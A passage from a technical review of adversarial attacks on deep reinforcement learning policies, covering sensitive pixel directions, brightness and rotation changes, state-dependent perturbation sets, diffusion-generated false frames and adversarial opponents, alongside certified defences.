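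The pictures are harder to interpret. In Freeway, the vanilla policy's sensitive pixels lie where the agent plays, while those of the adversarially trained policy form a grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerability from the features that matter for the game. Road Runner fits this explanation less well, because there it is the vanilla policy that has sensitive pixels in an area the agent cannot visit. In Bank Heist, the two kinds of policy have similar patterns, and Korkmaz identifies one sensitive patch as the fuel gauge. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so the gauge is relevant to playing well.

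### Directions shared across states and games

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether one perturbation would work throughout a game, or in a different game. If every frame had its own sensitive direction, an adversary would have to compute a new perturbation at each step. Korkmaz computed a direction v in a single random state, rescaled it to a fixed l_2 length κ, and added it to every observation in another episode. The control was random noise of the same length, with κ small enough that the noise had little effect.

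The figures below measure impact on vanilla policies, where 0 means no loss of score and 1 means the lowest score. The perturbations come from an elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's method that adds an l_1 term to make the perturbations sparser.

| Game | Random noise | New perturbation for every frame | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
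| Bank Heist | 0.078 | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 |
| Road Runner | 0.027 | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| James Bond | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.054 | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Time Pilot | 0.031 | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

In five of the six games, a single reused perturbation did more damage than one computed afresh for every frame. In James Bond, for example, fresh perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action in each state, while the reused one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. An attack built from minimal perturbations can therefore do much less damage than the worst case.

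How well a perturbation transfers between games depends on the attack. With Carlini and Wagner's original method, a perturbation from another game had an impact of 0.966 in Pong and 0.919 in Road Runner, but below 0.04 in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot, which is no worse than random noise. Therefore, only some directions are shared, and only across some games.

Korkmaz then took directions from vanilla policies and applied them to SA-DDQN policies:

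| SA-DDQN policy | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Bank Heist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

The defended Pong policy lost by the largest possible margin under a perturbation that was not computed for it. This result doesn't test the policy's 100% certification rate, because the certificates cover only changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, while κ limits the perturbation's l_2 length. Any single-frame perturbation with an l_2 length above 0.33 must change at least one pixel by more than 1/255, and a sparse one does so at a much shorter length. The experiment does show that the policy is vulnerable to perturbations whose l_2 length is no greater than that of harmless noise.

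Korkmaz's paper concludes that the two kinds of policy "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions", but these numbers show only that a vanilla policy's high-sensitivity direction also harms the defended policy. The defended policy may be more sensitive to other directions.

### Sensitivity that moves

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz's 2024 paper, looks for those directions in each policy separately. For every visited state s_i, the method computes a gradient g_i, the direction in which a small change to the observation most rapidly lowers the log-probability of the greedy action. It then forms the matrix

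L = (1/n) Σ over i of g_i g_iᵀ

and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is the single direction that overlaps most, in the squared average, with the gradients of all the states. It has one entry per pixel, so one can display it as a picture.

The SA-DDQN policies also had strong directions of this kind, concentrated on small groups of pixels in different places from those of the vanilla policies. In Road Runner and Freeway, the gradient's strength also jumped more from state to state. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats these jumps as extreme instability, but the plotted gradients are standardised, so they show how uneven a policy's sensitivity is, not whether it is higher overall. Some of the jumps may come from close decisions, because the gradient is also large when two actions are nearly tied and small when one is far ahead.

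The measurements behind "different places" in 2024 and "the exact same" directions in 2022 are compatible if we drop the word "exact". A policy can be most sensitive to one group of pixels and still perform badly when a vanilla policy's perturbation changes another group. To measure how much the directions overlap, one could compute vᵀLv, where v is the vanilla policy's direction and L is the defended policy's matrix, and divide it by the largest eigenvalue of L. A result near 1 would mean that the vanilla direction is almost as strong as the defended policy's own.

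The 2024 paper already uses this kind of ratio to compare different runs. The ratio between two unattacked runs was 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong, so in Pong the main direction changes considerably even without an attack or a new training method. This is a reason to interpret the pictures cautiously. Two vanilla policies trained from different random starts may also be sensitive in different places, and only a comparison with several such policies could show how much of the movement is due to adversarial training.

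The frequency result also changes somewhat. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Fourier transforms for the adversarially trained policies are spread more evenly and smoothly than those for the vanilla policies, and they are oriented differently. This is not the same as a shift to lower frequencies. The new result neither refutes nor clearly confirms the one from 2021, because a main gradient direction and an average of minimal perturbations are different quantities.

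### One defence and one author

Korkmaz is the sole author of all these studies of policies, including a 2023 paper that applies E(f) to River Raid and argues that robustness to high-frequency changes leaves policies vulnerable in other frequency bands. The evidence on adversarially trained policies comes from three or four Atari games, and the 2021 and 2022 papers average their tests over ten episodes. The 2021, 2022 and 2024 comparisons all use SA-DDQN as the defence. The image-classifier studies are independent, but they support only the frequency result, and only by analogy.

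Other defences train differently, so it is an open question whether they leave the same traces. RADIAL, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), and the later CAR-DQN, from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, use the same four games. CAR-DQN gives the most weight to the largest errors in the Bellman equation inside the ball, instead of adding a separate penalty on flips. In the 2024 comparison, 89.8% of RADIAL's actions in Pong and 98.6% of CAR-DQN's were certified, and both kept a perfect score of 21 under attack. These figures show how well a defence works at 1/255, but not where its remaining sensitivity lies. More recent work on certified returns has the same limitation, including *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which covers Bank Heist, Freeway and a one-round version of Pong.

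Researchers could carry out an independent replication with existing methods. They would run the 2021 search on several networks per defence, report which version of SA-DQN they used, count the states where the search succeeded, and compute a certificate for each of those states.

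## Shifts that the norm ball leaves out

Researchers want to study changes that a person would overlook and that leave the right action the same. Such changes are hard to measure directly, so researchers use the l_p ball as a stand-in, because a limit on ‖ŝ − s‖_p is easy to write down and enforce. This works well for a change of one grey level per pixel but badly for a camera that slips slightly in its mount. If a white object on a black background moves one pixel to the left, pixels along its edges change by 255 grey levels, the largest l_∞ distance possible, although most people would not notice the movement.

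### Brightness, blur and rotation in Atari games

In the 2023 study, Korkmaz tested vanilla Atari policies under six everyday changes to the image: the change of brightness and contrast, a median blur that replaces each pixel with the median of a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 block, a rotation of 1.4 to 5 degrees, a shift of up to two pixels in each direction, a slight change of perspective, and the blocky artefacts of image compression. None of these changes requires access to the network, unlike Carlini and Wagner's perturbations.

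Each cell below gives the impact on the score, averaged over ten runs, and then the average perceptual distance from the original picture. An impact of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum.

| Change | James Bond | Bank Heist | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.45 / 0.262 | 0.98 / 0.066 | 1.00 / 0.613 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.91 / 0.011 | 0.97 / 0.031 | 1.00 / 0.219 |
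| Median blur | 0.64 / 0.071 | 0.98 / 0.167 | 1.00 / 0.035 |
| Rotation | 0.64 / 0.028 | 1.00 / 0.052 | 0.99 / 0.102 |
| Shift | 0.87 / 0.065 | 0.99 / 0.049 | 1.00 / 0.246 |
| Perspective | 0.87 / 0.012 | 1.00 / 0.040 | 1.00 / 0.014 |
| Compression | 0.88 / 0.133 | 0.98 / 0.024 | 0.96 / 0.251 |

The clearest result is in James Bond, where a mild brightness change (a pixel at grey level 100 moves to 110) left the agent with 45 points, against 285 under Carlini and Wagner's method. Across all five games in the study, the everyday change was perceptually closer to the original in 27 of 30 comparisons and had the higher impact in 24. The count of 24 is less impressive than it looks, because most impacts are close to 1 and differ very little. Even in James Bond, the impact figure of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.23.

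The result for perceptual distance depends on how large the adversarial perturbation is. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of distance in the game Freeway. The distance was 0.0018 for a gradient attack limited to 1/255 in l_∞, 0.035 for a one-degree rotation, and 0.167 for a gradient attack limited to 15/255. The rotation was therefore about twenty times as far from the original as the small attack, but closer than the large one. Korkmaz doesn't give the l_p size of the perturbations from 2023, but their perceptual distances, between 0.066 and 0.613, suggest that they were well above one grey level, although the games differ. The claim that everyday changes look more like the original than adversarial perturbations do therefore holds when the perturbations are large, but probably fails when they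 are at the usual certified radius.

Some of the settings are also hard to call imperceptible. In River Raid, the brightness formula multiplies each pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If values outside the legal range are clipped, pixels darker than grey level 115 turn black and those brighter than 220 turn white. The measured perceptual distance (LPIPS) is still only 0.215, lower than the 0.271 for Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. LPIPS may understate the change because it was calibrated on photographs rather than game frames.

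A policy that loses at Pong under median blurring may lose because the blur has erased the ball, which is a different fault from being vulnerable to invisible noise. A 3 by 3 median filter erases any bright object of four pixels or fewer on a dark background, because such an object can never fill five of the nine places in the filter's window. The ball may well be that small once the frame has been shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

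Policies trained to play games from pixels can fail when the image rotates by a degree or two, and an l_∞ ball with a radius of one grey level excludes such rotations.

### Are adversarially trained policies less robust?

Korkmaz claims that adversarial training makes policies less robust than vanilla training does. The study compares vanilla policies with two defences, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. For Q-networks, RADIAL computes the range of values each action can take inside the norm ball and penalises overlaps between the ranges.

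The claim is based on experiments that vary the strength of one change at a time. In one, adding between 3.1 and 20 grey levels to every pixel raised the impact on the adversarially trained policy close to 1 but had a negligible effect on the vanilla policy. Korkmaz reports that vanilla policies were also more robust over a wide range of contrast, rotation and compression settings.

A second set of results, at fixed settings, doesn't support the claim. It compares two defences with vanilla training under six changes in two games, giving 24 comparisons. The defended policy had a higher impact in 11 of them, by at most 0.04, a lower impact in eight, and the same impact in five. The largest difference by far favours SA-DDQN in Bank Heist, where blurring had an impact of 0.003 on it and 0.98 on the vanilla policy. SA-DDQN also did better under blurring in Pong, at 0.81 against 1.00. Most other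 values are so close to 1, indicating that both policies collapsed, that the comparison can't separate them. Korkmaz kept the settings from the tests on vanilla policies, which may have made the defences look better. That is a good reason to trust the sweeps more, though the blur result still shouldn't be ignored.

A defence against perturbations in one norm ball gives no guarantee outside it. The training losses of SA-DDQN and RADIAL depend only on observations within ε of the true state, and a brightness shift of 3.1 grey levels is about three times the usual radius of 1/255. If a policy fails under this shift, its certificate can still be correct, because it does not cover brightness changes that large.

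This reply defends the certificates but doesn't address the practical worry. People train policies inside the ball because they hope for robustness to small changes in general, and if a policy loses its tolerance for a brighter picture, its certified radius doesn't show the loss. It is less clear whether adversarial training regularly causes such losses. A uniform shift of 3.1 grey levels lies inside an l_∞ ball of radius 4/255, and Wu and Vorobeychik's 30-step attack at 5/255 left a convex SA-DQN policy for Bank Heist with most of its score. Either that attack missed a simple brightness shift or the weakness varies between networks and games. Training several networks per method and repeating the sweeps would settle the question.

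### One radius for every reading

A single radius suits a robot even less well than an image, because the robot's readings have different units. The Hopper test by Chen and colleagues, which adds a constant error to one reading at a time, also covered errors smaller than 0.4. The scores are averages over 20 episodes, and the policy scored 3,548 without errors:

| Reading with the error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
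|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |
| Thigh joint velocity | 3,580 | 3,484 | 3,373 | 2,896 |

Rescaling each reading once would not fully solve the problem. The policy is most sensitive to the robot's height for errors up to 0.3, but to its angular velocity at an error of 0.4. Sensitivity also varies between states, and Chen and colleagues point out that a robot about to fall is easier to destabilize than one standing firmly.

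(The test adds only positive, constant errors. An adversary would choose the sign afresh at every step, so the torso angle may be less harmless than it looks.)

### Choosing the loss before the set

Chen and colleagues therefore fix a tolerated loss τ of discounted return and look for the largest boxes of perturbations that respect it. If w_i(s) is the error allowed in reading i in state s, the problem is to

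maximise E[ w₁(s) + … + w_m(s) ] subject to V^π − V^{π∘ν} ≤ τ for every adversary ν that stays inside the boxes,

with the average taken over the states that the unattacked policy visits.

Solving this exactly would require knowing where every possible attack leads. Besides averaging over unattacked states and penalising changes in the action distribution, they approximate the effect of a perturbation by its slope and curvature, and then replace the curvature matrix with a larger diagonal one so that each reading can be treated separately. This gives a formula simple enough to evaluate during play:

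w_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s)

Here g_i(s) is the rate at which the expected advantage of the policy's actions changes with reading i, and M_i(s) is the bound on the curvature. κ is a single number for the whole policy and grows with τ. The limits are narrower for readings where the policy is weaker. With κ = 0.5, a reading with a slope of 0.1 and a curvature bound of 2 gets a width of 0.2, and one with a slope of 0.4 and a curvature bound of 5 gets 0.02.

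The tolerance τ predicts the loss in return better than the radius ε does. On HalfCheetah, with an l_∞ radius of 0.15, one defended policy lost 9.7 units of discounted return and the vanilla policy lost 321. With τ = 20, the losses of the four policies ranged from 4 to 20.

It is still only a guide. Chen and colleagues ran 48 tests, covering three robots, four training methods and four tolerances. The loss under the worst of four attackers stayed within the tolerance in 37 tests and exceeded it in 11, by amounts that ranged from slight to severe. With a tolerance of τ = 40, a Hopper policy trained alongside a learned adversary lost 128, and so did an SA-PPO policy for Walker2d. A stronger attacker might have exceeded the tolerance in more tests.

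Most of the trouble comes from the strength of the penalty on changes in the action distribution, which the user has to tune. For the Hopper policy just mentioned, raising the strength from the chosen 0.0075 to 0.02 cut the loss from 128 to 18. For vanilla PPO on Hopper, a strength ten times too small raised the loss from 21 to 235. The formula also assumes that no width reaches its upper limit of 2.5. Chen and colleagues treat many widths at the limit as a warning sign, but the Hopper policy that lost 128 had only 0.3% of its widths there, while an SA-PPO policy with 7.5% stayed within its tolerance.

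A more basic problem is that τ refers to the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps into an episode counts for less than 5% of an immediate one, so an attack can ruin the rest of a 1,000-step run while barely reducing the discounted return. With τ = 20, one WocaR policy for HalfCheetah lost 19.9 of its discounted return of 331, which counts as a success, but its total score over the episode fell from 3,952 to 2,340. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the average reward instead.

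The objective also adds widths in different units, so measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians would change which box counts as largest.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Schott and colleagues also let the size of the perturbation vary with the state, but their limit concerns what an agent could still achieve. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if the best policy adapted to that attack can still get at least

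Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

from the current state and action. Q_clean is the best achievable value without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest attack in the ball. If these are 100 and 20, then α = 0.6 rules out any attack under which no policy could reach 68. At α = 0, every attack in the ball is allowed. On a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross, the limit forces the perturbation to be small, while in open country it can use the whole radius.

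The same formula determines how cautious the agent becomes. If attacks push values down to the limit, the agent compares actions by (1 − α) · Q_worst + α · Q_clean. It takes a detour around the bridge when the worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. With α = 0.6 that factor is 1.5, so the agent gives up 10 points of normal reward only if the worst case improves by more than 15 points.

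Nobody knows the best policy against every attack on a simulated robot, so Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the agent being trained. A critic predicts that copy's return for 40 perturbation lengths, each 0.75 times the one before, and they scale the attack to the longest length that meets the limit. In their HalfCheetah experiments, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over a wide range of test lengths, and 0.6 was best. The agent trained with 0.6 did better than those trained on fixed or random lengths, even without an attack.

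The evidence comes from one robot, three training runs per setting, and mainly a one-step gradient attack, so a learned adversary might find much more. The limit also makes more sense as a training schedule than as a description of real attackers, who have no reason to leave the bridge passable.

### Pictures of something that isn't there

The changes described so far mostly preserve the contents of the image. Sun and colleagues argue that this is why recent defences appear so effective. In their driving simulator, an l_∞ attack with a radius of 15/255 covers the image in visible noise, but the pedestrians stay where they are, and a defence that removes noise recovers the scene.

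Their own attack, SHIFT, produces a clean picture of a different situation. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They train it on recorded play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, they adjust each step to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action the policy chooses when shown the false picture ŝ. A second adjustment keeps the picture realistic, using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal frames, which rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly.

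SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history, and in the driving example it deletes a pedestrian from the crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the agent has already seen, so it can build up a consistent false history in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The results below are for attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. This defence uses a diffusion model to clean up its observations. Without an attack, an undefended DQN scores 34.1 in the same game.

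| Attack on every frame | Score | Actions changed | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.0018 |
| Gradient attack, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.1669 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.0351 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.0175 |

SHIFT-O did more damage than the rotation while changing fewer actions, and its images were closer to the true ones than those of the smallest gradient attack. In Pong, almost every defence lost completely or almost completely to both versions.

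Sun and colleagues' results also show that training inside the ball does not consistently help or hurt outside it. Under SHIFT-O in Freeway, SA-DQN scored 19.4 and the vanilla DQN 1.2. In the driving simulator, SA-DQN scored lower than the vanilla network, 5.4 to 9.8.

The argument that norm-bounded attacks can't change the meaning of an image applies mainly to l_∞. Moving a white four-pixel object across a black frame changes eight pixels completely. The l_∞ distance is 1, far outside a radius of 15/255 (0.059). The l_2 distance is 2.8, within the matching single-frame budget of 4.9. The l_1 distance is 8, within even the budget of 27.7 that matches an l_∞ radius of one grey level. Huang's group observed an l_1 attack draw a fake ball in Pong in 2017.

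SHIFT also may not expose a fault in the policy, since a driver who sees an empty crossing should drive on. If the false image is a plausible view of another situation, every policy that relies on that one camera will make the same mistake. Smoothing inside a norm ball can't prevent this, but memory or a second sensor might. Sun and colleagues note that a single true frame can expose SHIFT-I, and that SHIFT-O makes objects vanish abruptly, which an agent that knows its surroundings could notice. They found no attack that changes the meaning, fits the history and stays close to the true scene at once. They also assume a very powerful attacker, with access to the true state in real time, the policy and any defence, and complete control over what the camera shows.

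### Opponents who mislead by how they behave

In practice, attackers rarely have direct control over a policy's observations. Another driver can influence what a car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or remove a building from the image. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, describes an attack that needs no access to the observations.

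The victims were policies for simulated humanoid robots, which an earlier OpenAI team had trained by self-play, that is, against copies of themselves. Gleave's team froze each victim and trained an opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using less than 3% of the victim's training time. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the trained blocker lies on the ground moving its limbs. It never stands up or touches the runner, but the runner usually fails. The same kind of opponent also works as a goalkeeper in a penalty shoot-out. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls over loses, so the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring.

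To find out why this works, Gleave's team replaced the victims' view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded victims won less often against normal opponents but did far better against adversarial ones, so the damage came from what the victims saw rather than from physical interference.

The victim received the true state at every step, so in the terms of the state-adversarial decision process, the attack works at ε = 0, where the performance gap is zero by definition. A certificate for a ball around each state in ordinary play does not cover states that only a strange opponent would create. The robust Markov decision process is the closest formal model, because to the victim, the opponent is part of the rule that produces the next state.

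Further training helped somewhat. The team trained a victim for 20 million more steps, with half of the episodes against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The victim learned to withstand that adversary with only a small loss in performance elsewhere. Repeating the attack produced another opponent that beat it, this time by tripping it. Gleave takes the need for physical contact as a sign that the victim had become more robust, which seems reasonable.

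### The case for keeping the ball

Researchers keep using the norm ball despite the many failures outside it, partly because failures inside it are easier to identify as errors. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out about images, a failure caused by a change of one grey level is plainly an error. People can still argue about whether a good player would have coped with a five-degree rotation or a missing pedestrian.

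A norm and a radius also take one line to state, and they are the same for every policy. Tailored sets take longer to describe and differ between policies, which makes scores harder to compare. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper with τ = 40, the vanilla policy scored 2,490 under attack and the SA-PPO policy scored 1,198. The vanilla policy's higher score does not by itself show that it is more robust, because the SA-PPO policy had a wider set and so faced larger errors in almost every reading. A fair comparison would have to account for widths that vary by reading and by state. At a fixed ε, both policies face the same limit, so their scores can be compared directly.

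Proofs that use interval and linear bounds rely on the ball's simple shape, and some of the alternatives are simple enough for the same methods to work. A box with a different width w_i for each reading is no harder to certify than an l_∞ ball, because the calculation starts from w_i instead of ε. Brightness and contrast shifts also look manageable, since every altered pixel in a given frame is a linear function of two numbers, as long as nothing is clipped. One could treat those two numbers as the network's inputs and bound the Q-values over a range of both. Rotation is harder because pixel values depend on the angle in a complicated way.

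There is not yet a usable set of realistic false observations for a proof to cover. Sun and colleagues define a realistic observation by its distance from the states that some policy could reach, but those states are usually unknown, so they use the autoencoder's error instead. A proof would then have to cover every observation the autoencoder accepts, and its value would depend on how well the autoencoder recognizes realistic ones.
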